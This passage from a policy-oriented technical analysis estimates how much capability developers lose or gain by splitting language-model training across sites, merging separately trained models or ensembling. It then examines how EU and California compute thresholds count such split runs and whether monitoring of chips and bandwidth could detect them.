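For the same compute, an undersized model needs more training text. Thérien and colleagues cite 10 to 40 trillion tokens for the largest existing runs and an estimate of 300 trillion for all available text. Training a 72-billion-parameter model with 10^26 FLOP would take about 230 trillion tokens, which is most of that estimate, while a model of the best size would need 18 trillion. A small developer is unlikely to have collected anything close to 230 trillion tokens, and much of the text that exists is low quality.

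The alternative is to train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes over a dataset are almost as good as new text, and that the benefit then fades. Its formula for the amount of new text that would be equally useful is

D_eff = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(P−1)/15.4)))

where U is the number of different tokens and P is the number of passes.

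| Passes | Worth in new text | Share of training tokens that count |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 U | 93% |
| 10 | 7.8 U | 78% |
| 16 | 10.6 U | 66% |
| 40 | 15.2 U | 38% |

When model size is fixed, the last column also gives the compute-equivalent fraction. Repeating the dataset can never be worth more than 16.4 times the original data, however long training continues.

At the best model size, a split run needs exactly as much text as a single run, so a shortage of data hurts both equally and doesn't lower the fraction. A shortage puts the split run at a disadvantage only when small sites force the developer to train a small model for too long.

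### How the losses combine

Suppose a developer has 64 sites of sixteen H100s each and six trillion tokens of good text, and wants to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, which would take just over nine months. Each worker processes about 262,000 tokens per step. If the losses are independent, their fractions multiply.

The table compares three arrangements. In the first, every site is a separate worker with a 72-billion-parameter model. In the second, the sites form 16 pipelines of four, each holding the full 290-billion-parameter model. In the third, a rich developer trains the larger model at two big campuses. The synchronisation figures for the small sites come from Horoi and colleagues' measurements of IsoLoCo with 64 and 16 workers, and the batch figures use the formula from the Zhang study.

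| Source of loss | 64 separate sites | 16 pipelines of four sites | Two large campuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| Rare synchronisation | 0.32 | 0.70 | About 1 |
| Batch size | 0.93 | 0.96 | About 1 |
| Repeated text | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |
| Combined | 0.15 | 0.67 | About 1 |

Training across the 64 separate sites is equivalent to a single run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about nine times what one site could do alone. With plain DiLoCo, which has a synchronisation fraction of 0.14, the multiple would be about four.

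The product is probably too pessimistic. Horoi and colleagues divided a fixed total batch among their workers, so each of the 64 processed far fewer than 262,000 tokens per step. Larger batches should reduce the synchronisation penalty, so multiplying the two factors counts some of the loss twice. Repeated text also does less harm to a model that already has more data than it can use well. Calculating the effects of model size and repetition together gives 0.50 to 0.53, slightly better than the product.

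Pipelines make a large difference because they remove the limit on model size and cut the number of workers from 64 to 16. They need a steady 3.8 gigabits per second in each direction between neighbouring sites. Sixteenfold compression reduces that to about 0.24 gigabits per second, but the results of Janson and colleagues imply a fraction of 0.64, which lowers the combined figure from 0.67 to 0.43. The arrangement is untested at this size, so these numbers are only a guide to which losses matter most.

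A well-resourced developer avoids nearly all of these limits. A campus with thousands of chips can hold a model of any size now in use. A run split between only two workers has little drift and doesn't need unusually large batches. The developer could still run short of good text, but a single run of the same size would have the same problem.

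## Training separately and merging at the end

Pipelines and DiLoCo need a connection between the sites throughout training. A developer who trains complete models separately needs one only at the start, to copy a shared checkpoint, and at the end, to collect the results, so bandwidth limits do almost nothing to prevent this kind of split. Merging works well for adding new subjects to a model that one long run has already made strong, with a compute-equivalent fraction of roughly 1 for the added training. But it is a poor substitute for longer training on the same kind of text, where, by a rough estimate, eight separate pieces are worth only two or three.

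### When averaging weights works

The simplest merge sets every parameter to the mean of its values in the separate models. This takes almost no computation, and the merged model requires no more computation to run than any one of the separate models.

Averaging the weights of separately trained models fails if they started from different random weights, because their parameters don't correspond. For example, a tiny network might have two units, each of which multiplies the input x by one weight, replaces a negative result with zero and multiplies by a second weight. The network adds the two outputs. In model A, both weights are 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second, so the network always outputs x. Model B has the same units in the opposite order and gives the same output. Averaging A and B sets every weight to 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input. A language model has thousands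 of interchangeable units in every layer, and two random starts will arrange them differently.

Models trained separately from the same random initialization can still fail when averaged. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained copies of one randomly initialized model on different kinds of text and then averaged their weights. The averaged model had a perplexity in the thousands, compared with about 20 for an ordinary model of that size.

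*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) tested how much training the copies have to share. Two copies of a partly trained network finish training with different random noise, and their final weights are then blended in varying proportions. If the error doesn't rise anywhere along the line between the two sets of weights, the copies have linear mode connectivity, and their average should work. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough for one small image classifier, but a larger one needed 20%.

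Language models that specialize in different subjects seem to need more shared training before they split. When Li and colleagues varied how much of a fixed compute budget went to shared training, averaging the models worked best at about 60 to 70%, although 40% was enough for the larger of the two model sizes they tested.

The shared start is itself an ordinary single run, which raises the minimum for the fraction. If it takes a share s of the total compute and k equal pieces divide the rest, a developer who keeps just one piece has a model trained with s + (1 − s)/k of the total. With s = 0.6 and k = 8, that is 0.65 without any merging.

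### What averaging can gain

Near a minimum, the loss is roughly bowl-shaped. For this case, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, show that the expected excess loss of an average of N similar, independent branches is

B + V/N

B depends on the distance from the branches' mean position to the minimum, and V on how widely the branches scatter around that mean, so averaging them reduces only V.

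Suppose a model has one weight, x, whose best value is 10, and the excess loss is (x − 10)²/2. Eight separate runs start at 0 and end near 4, with a standard deviation of 1. The expected excess loss is 18.5 for one run and 18.06 for the average of all eight. The average stays near 4 because each run repeated the same move from 0 to about 4, whereas a single run with eight times as many updates would have kept moving towards 10.

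Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in real models. They fine-tuned nine experts on maths, science and code at each of seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and evaluated 10,866 merges. The average loss for k experts followed

L = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

where N is the model size and b is a small constant. Six of the nine experts already gave about 90% of the improvement. Further experts bring the loss closer to L∞, a limit that falls for larger models but not for more experts.

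Wang and colleagues report that merging comes close to fine-tuning one model on all the domains while using negligible GPU time. The GPU time is negligible only if the experts already exist. A split run has to train them, and all of that compute counts toward its total.

The best result for averaging on a single data distribution comes from Huang and colleagues. They branched several runs from one pretrained checkpoint and gave each a small change, such as a different data order or learning rate. They kept the branches whose training loss was within 1% of the baseline's, averaged the best checkpoints in each, and then averaged the branches. For the same number of midtraining tokens, the merged model beat the best average of checkpoints from one long run. The advantage remained after identical fine-tuning.

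The nominal fraction is therefore above 1, but the single run had stopped using its compute well. Its benchmark scores levelled off as midtraining continued and eventually fell. As with staging, the gain comes from the recipe rather than from using separate sites. A full count would include any branches that failed the 1% test.

Averaging checkpoints within a single run is already routine and has much the same effect as a cooldown. Nvidia made the base model described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) by averaging checkpoints from a 500-billion-token stretch of training. Training separate experts for longer before merging them doesn't always help. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) cites experiments on image and text models in which experts trained far past their own best point made the merged model worse.

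### One model for each subject

In branch-train-merge, the developer trains a shared model, copies it, and continues training each copy on one domain, such as legal text or code. The merged system usually keeps the copies as separate models and combines their next-token probabilities, giving more weight to copies that have predicted similar text well.

Li and colleagues compared this with single models on eight domains used in training and eight that were not. Half of the updates went into the shared start. The table gives perplexities (lower is better). All rows except the second and third have the same compute budget and use models of 1.3 billion parameters.

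| Model | Training domains | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Single model, 750 million parameters, 58% of the compute | 14.7 | 19.3 |
| Single model, 350 million parameters, 18% of the compute | 16.3 | 20.8 |
| Eight domain models, predictions combined | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| The same, without a shared start | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| Eight models on random splits, predictions combined | 17.4 | 20.4 |
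| Eight domain models, weights averaged equally | 18.0 | 19.5 |

The domain models did much better than the single model. Based on the trend across single models, a single model would need roughly four times the training compute to match them, which is a nominal fraction of 4. But the domain models have 10.4 billion parameters in total, and running all of them takes eight times as much compute as running the single model.

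Averaging the models' weights avoids that drawback, but the equal average was worse overall than a single model trained with less than a fifth of the compute. Li and colleagues did better, reaching a perplexity of 13.4 on the training domains, by choosing the proportions of the average separately for each domain. This produces a different model for each domain rather than one general model.

The models trained on random splits also fell below the 18% row when averaged over all domains. This is suspiciously bad, because with half the compute in the shared start, one model alone should have been worth about 0.56 of the total compute. Part of the gap may be because the single model saw equal amounts of each domain, whereas the random splits came from pooled text. Even so, the benefit in the other rows evidently comes from specialization and not simply from having eight models.

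In a larger test, 64 models of 350 million parameters each matched a single 1.3-billion-parameter model with about 40% of its GPU time. Running only the eight most relevant models gave almost the same quality.

In *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) used software to group similar documents, so they didn't need labelled domains. They trained a copy of Meta's 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model on each group. On the web dataset C4, the combined models beat a single model trained with the same compute for any number of groups, and the best number grew with the amount of data. A system with 5.2 billion parameters in use matched a single 6.7-billion-parameter model with 29% of the larger model's training FLOP, a nominal fraction of 3.4. Random groups did much worse here too. They also trained 128 experts on 168 billion tokens using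 only eight chips at a time.

Part of this advantage probably comes from batch size. Every run took 10,000 steps, so with a total of 168 billion training tokens, the single model used batches of 16.8 million tokens, while each of 128 experts used batches of about 131,000. The formulas for critical batch size suggest that a single run with such large batches needs almost 80% more data than one with small batches. The formulas are only a rough guide here because the models were already pretrained, but a better-tuned single run might have closed much of the gap.

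### Joining the models under a router

A mixture-of-experts model is a fairer baseline, because it too can have many parameters and use only some of them for each token. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Branch-Train-MiX*. They started from Llama-2 7B and trained a maths expert on 201 billion tokens, a code expert on 210 billion and a Wikipedia expert on 42 billion. They then put the feedforward layers of these models and the original into one mixture-of-experts model, averaged the remaining weights, and trained the combined model on another 80 billion tokens so that a router could learn which experts to use.

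The next table compares the result with other ways of continuing training from the same model. The FLOP figures are estimates that assume 6 operations per token for each parameter in use and exclude the original Llama-2 training.

| Continued training | Tokens | FLOP | Parameters in use | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate experts, joined under a router | 533 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 | 11.1 billion | 47.9 |
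| Mixture of experts trained jointly, similar GPU time | 252 billion | 1.7 × 10^22 | 11.1 billion | 47.3 |
| Mixture of experts trained jointly, same data | 533 billion | 3.5 × 10^22 | 11.1 billion | 46.3 |
| One ordinary model, same data | 533 billion | 2.1 × 10^22 | 6.7 billion | 44.5 |
| Branch-train-merge, two models at a time | 453 billion | 1.8 × 10^22 | 13.4 billion | 43.4 |

Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that training experts separately is more efficient than training them jointly, which is true in GPU time. But joint training of a mixture of experts spends more time on communication, so the second row used only about 70% as many FLOP as the first. If the 0.6-point lead is real, the fraction is at least 0.7. An upper limit is hard to find because the jointly trained model with the most compute scored lower than the one with half as much. The order and mix of its data were different,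 which evidently mattered more than the compute.

Branch-train-merge did worse than one ordinary model trained with 18% more compute, and far worse than a jointly trained mixture trained with slightly less compute. The large advantage that Li and colleagues measured on text from separate domains did not reappear on these benchmarks.

*Branch-Train-MiX* still needs a period of joint training on all the data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removes that step. Each site trains its expert beside a frozen copy of the original model's feedforward layers, with the attention layers also frozen, so all the experts learn to work with the same frozen layers. Each site also trains its own row of the router, and the developer combines the rows at the end.

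Their starting model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens, and each expert was trained on 50 billion more. In a test with maths, code and educational text, the merged model scored 47.8 on average. A mixture of experts trained jointly scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much. Interpolating between those scores gives a fraction of about 1.2, or 1.05 if the developer skips a short extra round of router training. With 100 questions per subtask, the scores are too imprecise to distinguish either figure from 1. Averaging the experts' weights produced a model that scored 39.6, lower than the maths expert alone.

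Shi and colleagues also applied the method to OLMo 2 7B, starting from a checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens. With equal training compute, the merged model averaged 52.8 and the released OLMo 2 averaged 49.8. The merged model takes 2.5 times as much compute to run.

Later versions are mostly meant to make the experts smaller or easier to connect. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces full experts with low-rank ones, which have far fewer parameters. Branch-Train-Stitch, as *MixtureKit* (2025) describes it, keeps each expert whole and trains only light connecting layers. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (2026) pretrains the experts separately with a method that uses only loss values instead of ordinary gradients. In that setup, adding experts did not lower the loss at every GPU-time budget.

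In these router experiments, most of the compute went into one conventional run before the split. The original Llama-2 training used 77% of the total compute for *Branch-Train-MiX*, and the initial 4 trillion tokens were about 96% of the tokens in the OLMo 2 test. A fraction near 1 for the training after the split is therefore weak evidence about a model trained mostly in independent runs at separate sites.

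### Ensembles trained on the same data

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, usually trained on the same data with different random seeds. Since it doesn't average weights, the models don't have to start from the same weights. Averaging helps only if the models make different mistakes, because it can't remove a mistake that they all make.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found that this disagreement falls as a power law as the models share more of their training. Weight averaging needs a long shared start, but ensembles benefit from a short one, so no length is best for both.

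The same study found that disagreement between models also shrinks as they grow, but more slowly than the error they share. An ensemble should therefore compete better with one larger model as both get bigger. The comparison fixes the dataset and the total number of parameters, which also equalizes training compute. Four models of one billion parameters use the same FLOP as one of four billion if all five train on the same tokens.

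Ensembles help most clearly when text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on only 200 million tokens. With carefully tuned weight decay, a single model's loss fell towards 3.43 as its size increased. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models got below that limit. Training all three took about 1.3 times the compute of the largest single model tested, which had 1.4 billion parameters. By the fitted curve, no single model trained with that recipe would match the ensemble at any size, so the compute-equivalent fraction has no finite value.

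Kim and colleagues often compare models by total parameters, which can hide a difference in training compute. They note that two models of 300 million parameters beat one of 600 million. In their best settings, however, the smaller models each made 16 passes over the data and the larger one made eight, so the pair used twice the FLOP.

Ensembles also had an advantage in continued training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of maths. The average score was 35.8 for one model, 40.4 for an ensemble of four and 40.6 for an ensemble of eight. A single model trained on 73 billion tokens with the standard settings scored 39.2.

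Distillation removes most of the compute needed to run an ensemble. The ensemble generates text, and a new, smaller model trains on that text mixed with the original data. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models into one of 300 million parameters. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size, so it kept about 83% of the ensemble's gain. The total compute includes training all eight teachers, generating the text and training the student. But a student that learned from one teacher of its own size reached about 3.43. That is two thirds of the eight-teacher student's improvement, and a developer with one cluster could get it without an ensemble.

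Leading developers are not yet this short of text, so the ordinary case matters more. Suppose each of k models uses an equal share of the compute at its best size, and a share d of each model's loss above the floor is disagreement that a very large ensemble would remove. An ensemble of k removes about d(k − 1)/k, which gives

f = (1/k) × (1 − d(k − 1)/k)^(−1/γ)

The first factor is the floor, and the second is the benefit of combining the models. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a very large ensemble would lower the loss of a 300-million-parameter model from 3.57 to 3.34. Their estimate of the floor is about 1.9, so d is about 0.14. With the Chinchilla value of 0.155 for γ, the fractions are:

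| Models | Fraction | Equivalent single run, in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 2.6 |

With DiLoCo, by contrast, eight workers are equivalent to a single run of five or six pieces. The estimate for ensembles is sensitive to d, which comes from small models trained on heavily repeated text. If d were 0.3, the fraction for eight models would be 0.89. The slow decline in disagreement makes a higher value plausible for large models, but the equivalent run would still stop growing at some number of pieces. Each piece would also already have to be a capable model.

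### Breadth and depth

The highest fractions come from training each piece on a different subject. Here are the main results beside their floors. A floor is the fraction left if the developer keeps only the largest piece and any shared start.

| Merge | Compared with | Floor | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models on random splits, predictions combined | Single model of the same size as each piece | 0.56 | Below 0.2 |
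| Eight domain models, weights averaged equally | Single model of the same size as each piece | 0.56 | Below 0.2 |
| Eight domain models, predictions combined | Single model of the same size as each piece | 0.56 | Nominally about 4 |
| Three experts with joint training at the end, added compute only | Jointly trained mixture of experts | 0.36 | 0.7 or more |
| Three *FlexOlmo* experts, added compute only | Jointly trained mixture of experts | 0.33 | About 1 |
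| Ensemble of eight on the same data (estimate) | Single model of the best size | 0.13 | 0.3 |

Task scores suggest that merging adds breadth more readily than depth. Sukhbaatar and colleagues raised Llama-2 7B's maths score from 8.6 to 27.4 and its code score from 16.8 to 34.0, but its reasoning score only from 63.3 to 63.5. Llama-2 13B, a single run with about twice the compute of the original 7B model, scored 66.1 on reasoning but much lower on maths and code. Merging may not be the cause, since an ordinary model trained on the same extra data also stayed at 63.3 on reasoning. The extra data may have contained little that helps with reasoning.

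The OLMo 2 test has a similar pattern. The merged model led by 8.4 points in maths and 5.6 in code, but tied on a group of nine multiple-choice benchmarks, most of which test common sense and reading.

Some evidence suggests that a merged model can outperform each of the experts it combines. In the four-part test by Shi and colleagues, every expert scored lower than the original model on those nine benchmarks, but the merged model scored 71.0, compared with the original's 68.4. It also beat the best expert on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, 47.1 to 45.4. A jointly trained model with twice the compute scored 73.3 on the benchmarks and 54.4 on the reasoning tasks.

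The C4 results are the best argument that breadth could be enough. Much of what a model learns from general web text is knowledge about particular subjects, which separate experts can divide. If most of a frontier model's ability were like that, a developer could split nearly the whole run by subject after a short shared start. But if its ability depends more on skills that every subject helps to train, each expert would learn them from only its own share of the data. Settling the question would require comparing a large run split early by subject with a jointly trained mixture of experts that used equal FLOP. Experiments so far have split either small models early or larger ones after most of their training.

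## What splitting gains under a compute threshold

If a rule counts each piece of a split run separately and f is the compute-equivalent fraction, k pieces just under a threshold of T FLOP match a single run of

k × f × T

To prevent any model better than a single run of S FLOP would produce, a regulator therefore has to set the threshold at S/(k × f), where k × f is the margin. Since f is uncertain, it is safer to use a value from the top of the measured range. If that value is too high, the rule is only stricter than necessary.

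If the rule adds together the compute of the split runs, it needs no margin, because the developer has only T FLOP in total. Splitting that compute gives the equivalent of a single run of f × T FLOP, which is normally no more than T.

### Three cases

If ten pieces are trained one after another with complete checkpoints, the fraction is about 1, so the result matches a single run of 10T. On the same hardware, the ten pieces take ten times as long as one. A cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40% of rated speed reaches 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so it could finish ten pieces of that size in under ten months.

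Lowering the threshold by a fixed margin isn't enough, because the method doesn't limit the number of pieces. If the regulator lowered the threshold tenfold, the developer could divide the same run into a hundred pieces and finish on the same day with the same model.

In practice, time limits splitting because training methods improve while a run is under way, so a developer may do better by starting later. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g every year, and a run can't adopt improvements after it starts. A run of t years that has to finish by a fixed date then has a value proportional to t/g^t, which is highest at t = 1/ln(g). That is 11 months if g is 3 and five months if g is 10. A developer who can bring better data or methods into the later pieces has reason to continue longer, but ten pieces of ten months each would make little sense.

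Eight sites that synchronise rarely have a fraction of 0.6 to 0.8, so together they match a single run of about 5 to 6 times T. The split run takes roughly as long as one site would need for its own piece. A margin of 6.4 would cover eight sites but not the 64 that Horoi and colleagues tested, which were equivalent to 9 to 20 pieces.

A developer gains less from training models separately and merging them late, because the models share most of their training. The shared training counts toward each model's compute, but the developer does it only once. If it is a share a of each model's compute, k models of compute T each use aT + k(1 − a)T in total. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, the original Llama-2 training was about 90% of the largest expert's training. Eight experts in the same proportions would use 0.9T + 8 × 0.1T = 1.7T. With a fraction near 1, the merged model would match a single run of 1.7T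 in the experts' subjects, and probably a smaller run in other subjects.

By the rough estimate for ensembles, eight models trained separately on the same text are worth about 2.3T together. A margin of 2 to 3 therefore covers the cases researchers have tested. It would be too small if developers could split by subject much earlier. If the shared start were only half of each piece, eight experts would use 4.5T in total, and no large experiment has shown what fraction of that they would be worth.

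| Split | Equivalent single run | Cap per piece that holds the result to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ten resumed pieces | 10T | 10^24, and lower for more pieces |
| Eight synchronising sites | 4.8T to 6.4T | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Eight subject experts, merged late | 1.7T | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Ensemble of eight on the same text | 2.3T | 4.3 × 10^24 |

A lower threshold also covers developers who aren't splitting their training runs. Lowering the EU's threshold tenfold would already have brought in dozens of models by mid-2025. Adding up the compute of split runs would solve the problem without lowering the threshold.

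### The penalty and algorithmic progress

Any margin shrinks over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g every year, developers make up a factor of x in ln(x)/ln(g) years. Epoch AI estimated a 1.5-fold penalty for splitting a run across eight sites. At a threefold yearly gain, a developer makes up that loss in 0.37 years, or just under five months.

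The well-known estimate of threefold a year may be too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. His estimate covers better data and all stages of training, whereas the threefold estimate covers only pretraining. A newer paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), still relies on a rate close to threefold. It cites findings that the pretraining compute needed halves every 8.4 months, or falls 2.7-fold a year, and that algorithms cut the price of running models to a fixed score on graduate-level science questions by a factor of 3.2 a year.

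The table shows how many months of progress each factor is worth.

| Factor | Progress of 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year | 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (penalty for eight sites) | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 (penalty for 64 sites with plain DiLoCo) | 34 | 21 | 10 | 6 |
| 2.3 (gain from an ensemble of eight) | 14 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 5.5 (gain from eight sites) | 30 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 (gain from ten resumed pieces) | 40 | 25 | 12 | 7 |

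Other estimates are even further apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a rate of only 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at successive models that reached a given level of ability with less training compute than any before them. The weighted average is 60-fold a year and the median is 16-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at about sixfold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold.

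The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher's method counts anything that lets a later model catch up, including better data, while Gundlach's excludes data. The broader measure suits a compute threshold better, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous if its developer saved compute through better data. But as Ho points out, it can overstate progress when developers train models to do well on the benchmarks used to measure them.

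The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that a decade of progress might have cut the compute needed at 10^16 FLOP by only a factor of 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 that ignored scale. If this pattern holds for much larger runs, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP should weaken more slowly than one of 10^26. That is a long extrapolation, because the paper's experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP.

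Progress doesn't close the gap between a split run and a single run that start on the same day, since both can use the newest methods. How much the penalty matters therefore depends on what the regulator is trying to prevent. If it worries about a fixed ability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, then at most of these rates of progress a 1.5-fold penalty delays the split run by a few months. If it worries about whichever developer is ahead, progress doesn't make the penalty matter less. The EU's category is relative, because it covers models that match the most advanced ones, a level the Commission doesn't treat as fixed.

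*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators would have to keep lowering a threshold as training becomes more efficient, and that small unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 within a year to cover equally capable models. Allowing for a run split into ten resumed pieces takes the same tenfold reduction, but the reduction for efficiency would be needed again every year.

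### How the EU and California count the pieces

The EU adds together the compute used in each piece. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model from the start of its large pretraining run. Anything the provider later does to the model, or pays someone else to do, counts as work on that same model, even after release. A run split into ten pieces of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, with each piece resuming from the last, therefore counts as 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

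Providers are expected to estimate total compute before pretraining starts. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, they should keep monitoring the total for the rest of the model's life. Once they know that the model has reached or will reach the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. A developer who planned all ten pieces from the start would have to notify at the outset, and one who didn't would have to notify by the second piece.

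The compute total doesn't depend on where the chips are. One of the Commission's two methods multiplies the number of chips by their working time, rated speed and average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. Chips spread across eight sites are all included in the number of chips. Merging weights doesn't reduce the total either, because the provider must count the compute used to train all the weights it averages, combines or starts from.

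Three details leave some room:

- **Distillation.** The compute used to train a parent model doesn't count toward a student that learns from its output, although generating text for the student does count if the text isn't public. An ensemble distilled into one model could therefore have a much lower official total than its real one. By the estimate above, this is worth only two or three pieces.
- **Other companies.** A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. An unrelated company could add almost 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a model of 9 × 10^24 without becoming its provider, although the two amounts together exceed 10^25.
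- **Measurement error.** An estimate may be off by 30%, which is about as much compute as a run loses when a developer splits it across eight sites.

The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact justify it, so none of these gaps guarantees an exemption. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

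California's SB 53 also adds up compute across training stages. It counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification the developer makes to an earlier model, according to the text AGORA reproduces. The law covers anyone who has used or "intends to use" enough compute, so a developer who plans to reach the threshold in several stages should be covered from the start.

The law is less clear about a company that continues training someone else's model. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more compute than the threshold to train the model. On a plain reading, a company might not qualify until its own share of the training passes 10^26 FLOP. The law pools the revenue of affiliated companies for its $500 million test but doesn't mention pooling their compute, and it doesn't mention merged models.

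Splitting a run into successive stages thus gets around a threshold only if the rule ignores earlier stages, and neither of these laws does that for a single developer. The draft treaty separately allows 10^23 FLOP for further training on an existing model, which could create a similar problem. Unless that allowance is a total over the model's life, ten sessions could use 10^24 FLOP.

Splitting a run across sites doesn't reduce the total compute counted under either law. It matters mainly for rules that limit cluster size, which work by making a forbidden run take too long. If one permitted cluster needs two years for such a run, eight of them working at 0.7 of their combined speed need a little over four months. A regulator could lower the size limit by a factor of five or six, or count cooperating clusters as one. Counting them as one is more robust, because the limit would otherwise have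 to be lowered further as the number of sites grows, but the regulator then has to find out which clusters are cooperating.

### Whether thresholds can still work

Both laws depend largely on developers' own figures. The policy disagreement is partly about whether a government could detect a large run that the developer didn't report.

In his Hyperdimensional essay, Dean Ball says he thinks compute thresholds are useful only for a short time. As compute becomes cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies, so lawmakers have to raise it. But training also becomes more efficient, so the higher threshold exempts models as capable as those the law was meant to cover. Ball notes that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks. He adds that models can also become more capable by reasoning longer before they answer, which uses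 compute that a training threshold doesn't count.

He was less certain about splitting, and in 2024 thought it unclear whether a run could use data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips. Developers have since done both at modest scale. Many separate contributors trained Covenant-72B, and the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments combined two generations of hardware. Still, his argument from efficiency is stronger, because at tenfold progress a year, the whole gain from splitting a run across eight sites equals about nine months of progress.

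In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say fears about splitting are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run, even one spread over several sites, so a government can track their chip purchases. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of compute, and sharing that information could reveal a customer who splits a run among several providers.

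The article also argues that connecting many sites would require conspicuous fibre construction, but this is less convincing now that sites can synchronise rarely and compress what they send. The argument from ownership is more convincing, and the penalty for splitting strengthens it. With a fraction of 0.7, a split run needs 1.4 times as much computing as the single run it matches, so the developer needs more chips or has to use them for longer.

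Chips that belong to thousands of small owners would be harder to track. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, and that the largest data centres each held less than 2% of them. The compute used by projects that train models over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, these projects would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years.

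Epoch AI doubts that they will find enough willing owners to do so this decade. Its main comparison is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak, that network could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, far less than a current frontier run. A network with $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin's, could do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but it would need a comparable financial incentive.

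Such a project could fall short of the frontier and still exceed a compute threshold. The Folding@home figure is twice the EU's limit, although Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for 10,000 sites would make the result no better than a single run of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. EU law would still presume systemic risk, because its threshold applies to the compute used rather than the single-run equivalent. According to the European Commission, the provider of a model that many participants develop together is usually the project's coordinator. A public project would therefore have someone responsible for it, but it is unclear how a regulator would enforce the rules against a coordinator outside its reach.

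Scher and Thiergart consider a harder case, a state that secretly breaks an agreement it has signed. Such a state could tolerate a low fraction. They give the example of 20 medium-sized data centres that together do the work of one large one at 30% extra cost, which a government could easily afford. That is a fraction of 0.77, so the 20 sites could do about 15 times as much as one of them. With Horoi and colleagues' fractions for 16 sites, roughly 0.5 to 0.7, they could do 10 to 14 times as much, which hardly changes the conclusion.

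For this reason they would track the chips as well as large data centres. Medium-sized sites are hard to tell apart from ordinary data centres, but fewer than 20 factories make the chips. Inspectors could follow the chips from these factories, and they would not have to search the many data centres that have nothing to do with AI.

To support their proposed bandwidth limit, Scher and Thiergart calculate that ordinary training of a 405-billion-parameter model moves about 1.5 million times as much data in and out of a group of 128 chips as answering users' questions does. Even if infrequent synchronisation and compression together cut the training traffic 10,000-fold, as they assume, training would still need about 150 times as much bandwidth as answering questions. A limit slightly above the bandwidth required for answering questions would slow training about a hundredfold.

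The assumption has held up so far, since Covenant-72B's sites upload only about 2,000 times less than they would in ordinary training. But the limit has to be very low. Scher and Thiergart's illustrative figure is one megabit per second, whereas the draft treaty starts to count chips as one cluster at 25 gigabits per second, 25,000 times higher. They also acknowledge that the limit could block legitimate work with images and video, and that it would do little against a developer who uses most of the compute to generate training text. Transformer qualifies its own conclusion in a similar way, because reinforcement learning needs less communication between sites than pretraining.

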